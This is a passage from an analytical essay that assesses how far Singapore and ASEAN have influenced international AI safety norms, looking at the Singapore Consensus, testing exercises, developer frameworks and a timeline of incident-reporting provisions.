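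The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes the Consensus by its three original areas. It also draws on the Consensus for other points, including the monitoring of models and computing hardware across the AI industry. The report treats the Consensus as a source of ideas about safety and the Expanded Guide as a policy development.

But the two projects share many people, so the citations are not independent evidence of influence. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, and three of its senior advisers sit on the steering committee of the Consensus. Two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Consensus also worked on the report. Ideas have also moved in both directions. The report had a section on societal resilience five months before the Consensus gave the subject its own area.

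One priority does resemble Singapore's own work. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues call for benchmarks that measure safety in many languages, which was the subject of the joint exercise Singapore led. But they cite separate academic research for this, so Singapore may have helped promote the idea without originating it. The organisers also hope the Consensus will guide research funding. If a funder chose grant topics from the list and acknowledged this, that would be better evidence of influence than another citation.

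### Test methods adopted abroad

The strongest evidence of Singapore's influence on global norms comes from testing. Singapore led the ten-language exercise, in which institutes from several continents used a shared method. This is adoption abroad, though only for one project so far.

In October 2026, the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill called for basic safety infrastructure in every country and cited Singapore's testing institute as a model, according to The Straits Times.

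Gill was speaking at a conference in Singapore, where speakers have a reason to compliment the host. He also mentioned Britain, whose institute is older than Singapore's. His speech shows that a senior UN official considers Singapore's institute worth copying, but not that anyone has copied it. If Rwanda, for example, set up an institute with advice from Singaporean staff and used their tests, Singapore would have a much stronger claim to influence.

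The risk-assessment template in the 2024 Guide is probably the part of ASEAN's work that other regions could most easily adopt. Okolo and Raji consider such templates and the case studies a significant difference from the African Union's strategy, because organisations can easily adapt them. But the AU, which published its strategy five months after the Guide, suggested UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment instead. Its drafters had little time to consider the ASEAN template, so the AU's 2027 review will be a fairer test of the template's influence. If African ministries did adopt it, Singapore would deserve much of the credit, because ASEAN adapted the template from a Singaporean one.

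### Conduct by frontier developers

Voluntary texts can precede changes in what developers do. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. Bengio and colleagues list twelve that have done so, including Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Some companies had started before the summit, so the promise doesn't explain every framework. But the developers made the promise themselves, and outsiders could easily check whether they had published a document. The ASEAN guides differ on both points, because no frontier developer has to sign them and they don't define a breach.

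The companies' frameworks also show little sign of ASEAN's influence in their content. Most concentrate on weapons, advanced cyber-attacks and models that act autonomously. ASEAN puts fraud, deepfakes and bias first, and only a minority of the frameworks cover related harms. Nvidia's, for example, includes large-scale unlawful discrimination, and Cohere's includes child sexual exploitation. Many developers ban scams in their terms of use, but they have good commercial and legal reasons to do so regardless of what ASEAN recommends.

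Singapore's effect on conduct is also unclear. A companion to the 2026 Consensus sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the permissions it needs and ensuring people can interrupt it. The companion draws on practices collected from leading developers, so those companies shaped its content before it was published. It could still spread those practices to smaller firms, but showing that it had would require finding firms that restricted their agents' permissions after reading it.

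Companies' explanations for their conduct could provide earlier evidence of a new norm than the conduct itself. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the United States felt compelled to explain why it still used land mines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary without a norm against them. A comparable sign for ASEAN would be a developer feeling obliged to explain why it released a chatbot in Indonesia without testing it in Indonesian.

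### Which text on incident reporting came first

Incident reporting is a good provision to trace, because it appears in regional, national and international texts.

| Date | Text | Provision on incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code | Developers work towards sharing information on incidents |
| February 2024 | ASEAN Guide | Companies document errors internally |
| May 2024 | Singapore's generative AI framework | Companies notify governments and the public, depending on severity |
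| January 2025 | Expanded Guide | ASEAN develops a common understanding of incidents and how to report them |
| 2025 | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most advanced models report serious incidents |
| 2025 | California's law on frontier AI, SB 53 | Incident reporting becomes a legal requirement |
| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, second edition | Shared reporting is a priority across several risks |
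| September 2026 | Finnish-Norwegian declaration | Governments share reports of serious incidents |
| October 2026 | Singapore's proposed pilot | Interested countries test secure ways to share reports |

The idea did not originate with ASEAN. Singapore had a more detailed version eight months before the Expanded Guide, and both texts refer to work from elsewhere. The principle is also older than modern AI. The World Internet Conference suggests learning from nuclear safety, where a convention requires states to give immediate notice of an accident that may affect other countries.

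ASEAN might still have helped spread the idea. The EU's code and California's law both appeared after the Expanded Guide, but that order alone is weak evidence of influence. European officials were implementing their own AI Act, and Californian legislators could draw on many earlier texts. The code and the law also went further than the Expanded Guide.

Singapore's role is easier to trace. It recommended reporting in its own framework, chaired the group that wrote the Expanded Guide, hosted the talks behind the Consensus, signed the September declaration and then proposed a pilot. Finnemore and Sikkink would expect such persistence from a norm entrepreneur. If other countries join the pilot and use its format, Singapore will have shaped the practice, though it didn't invent the idea.

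Governments on several continents could also have adopted the same remedy without reading one another's guidance, because they all faced a growing number of AI failures. The World Internet Conference, using OECD data, counts about 400 documented AI risk incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, though better documentation may account for some of that rise.

### Separating Singapore from ASEAN

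International organisations and experts already tend to treat Singapore separately from ASEAN. The World Internet Conference lists Singapore's frameworks among national initiatives and ASEAN's guides among regional ones. The companion report on AI agents describes how governments approach each principle, using the United States, China, Singapore and the EU as examples. The list of contributors to the 2026 Consensus includes no ASEAN body.

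Most of the documented borrowing is by ASEAN's guides from Singapore's frameworks, though Singapore could in principle carry the region's ideas abroad as chair of the WG-AI. To reach the rest of the world, Singapore used its own conference for the Consensus, the UN General Assembly for its convention proposal, and a meeting hosted by Finland and Norway for the incident pilot.

If Singapore had never belonged to ASEAN, it would probably still have its testing institute, its place in the international network and its working relations with both American and Chinese laboratories. Most of the influence described here depends on those assets. Crediting that influence to ASEAN would make the regional approach look more effective than it has been, and would suggest to other regions that they could get the same results from a voluntary guide alone.

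ASEAN's contribution could grow in 2027, when Singapore chairs the bloc. If all eleven members supported the incident pilot, and other governments joined because it had become a regional project, ASEAN would deserve part of the credit. The best evidence of its influence would be a government joining at ASEAN's invitation after turning down Singapore's.

### The argument that regional texts only repeat older ideas

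Sceptics can argue that regional frameworks contain few original ideas to spread. The OECD, the EU and UNESCO had all published principles with much of the same content before the ASEAN Guide appeared. If a Brazilian ministry and ASEAN both ask for transparency, they may have drawn on the same UNESCO document.

The surveys that Natorski reviews partly support this argument, since they find the same core principles in guidelines from around the world. But one of them found that governments and private companies dominated the field, while international organisations were less prominent. This makes it harder to argue that all the ideas come from the OECD and UNESCO. Counting documents can't settle where the ideas came from, though, because a UNESCO text copied by fifty ministries would still count as one document.

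The best argument that regional frameworks matter, even when they repeat existing norms, is that norms form partly through repetition. Women's suffrage would have remained the practice of a few countries if most others had not followed the pioneers. ASEAN can likewise strengthen a norm it didn't invent. A minister who would reject an EU demand for bias testing as interference might accept the same recommendation in an ASEAN guide that the minister's own government had approved. This is plausible given Acharya's account of localisation, in which people accept a foreign idea more readily when it fits their existing practices.

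This reply works better for fairness and transparency than for severe risks. Natorski notes that even on the familiar principles, researchers found substantive differences in how guidelines interpret and implement the same words. On severe risks, ASEAN has acknowledged that AI could help someone build a weapon, but it hasn't asked developers to withhold a model that can. Its endorsement strengthens shared concern about these risks more than it strengthens shared expectations of how developers should act.

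Wide adoption could also spread a weaker version of a norm. If other regions copied the ASEAN Guide, which lacks Singapore's advice on audits, more companies would learn to assess their own systems, but fewer governments would learn to check the results.

### Evidence that would show cause

Scholars work out which manuscripts were copied from which by looking for shared mistakes, because two scribes rarely make the same odd mistake independently. The same method could help trace whether one AI guide influenced another. The ASEAN Guide, for example, has three risk tiers but never defines the middle one. If a guide from another region had the same three tiers and the same gap, its drafters would almost certainly have worked from the ASEAN text. A shared commitment to fairness would not be evidence that they had.

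Drafting records would be more direct evidence. For instance, ASEAN's acknowledgement that its template came from Singapore establishes the origin of that part of the text. Global bodies could publish similar credits or release drafts that show who proposed a passage and when. Interviews with negotiators would also help if people from other delegations confirmed their accounts, since diplomats have reason to remember their own role as decisive.

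Researchers would need a comparison to show that ASEAN had changed developers' conduct. Suppose ASEAN asks developers to improve their safeguards in Khmer. A year later, a widely used model refuses 92% of harmful requests in Khmer, up from 80%, and ASEAN claims credit for the 12-point improvement. But the same model went from 80% to 90% in Nepali, although no regional body asked for that. General progress probably explains about ten of the twelve points. With 600 prompts in each language, the other two could easily be due to chance.

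A larger difference would be more convincing, especially if it appeared in several Southeast Asian languages soon after the request and the developer had mentioned ASEAN in its own records. Researchers would have to run the first round of tests before ASEAN made its request, because developers withdraw old models, which can then no longer be tested.
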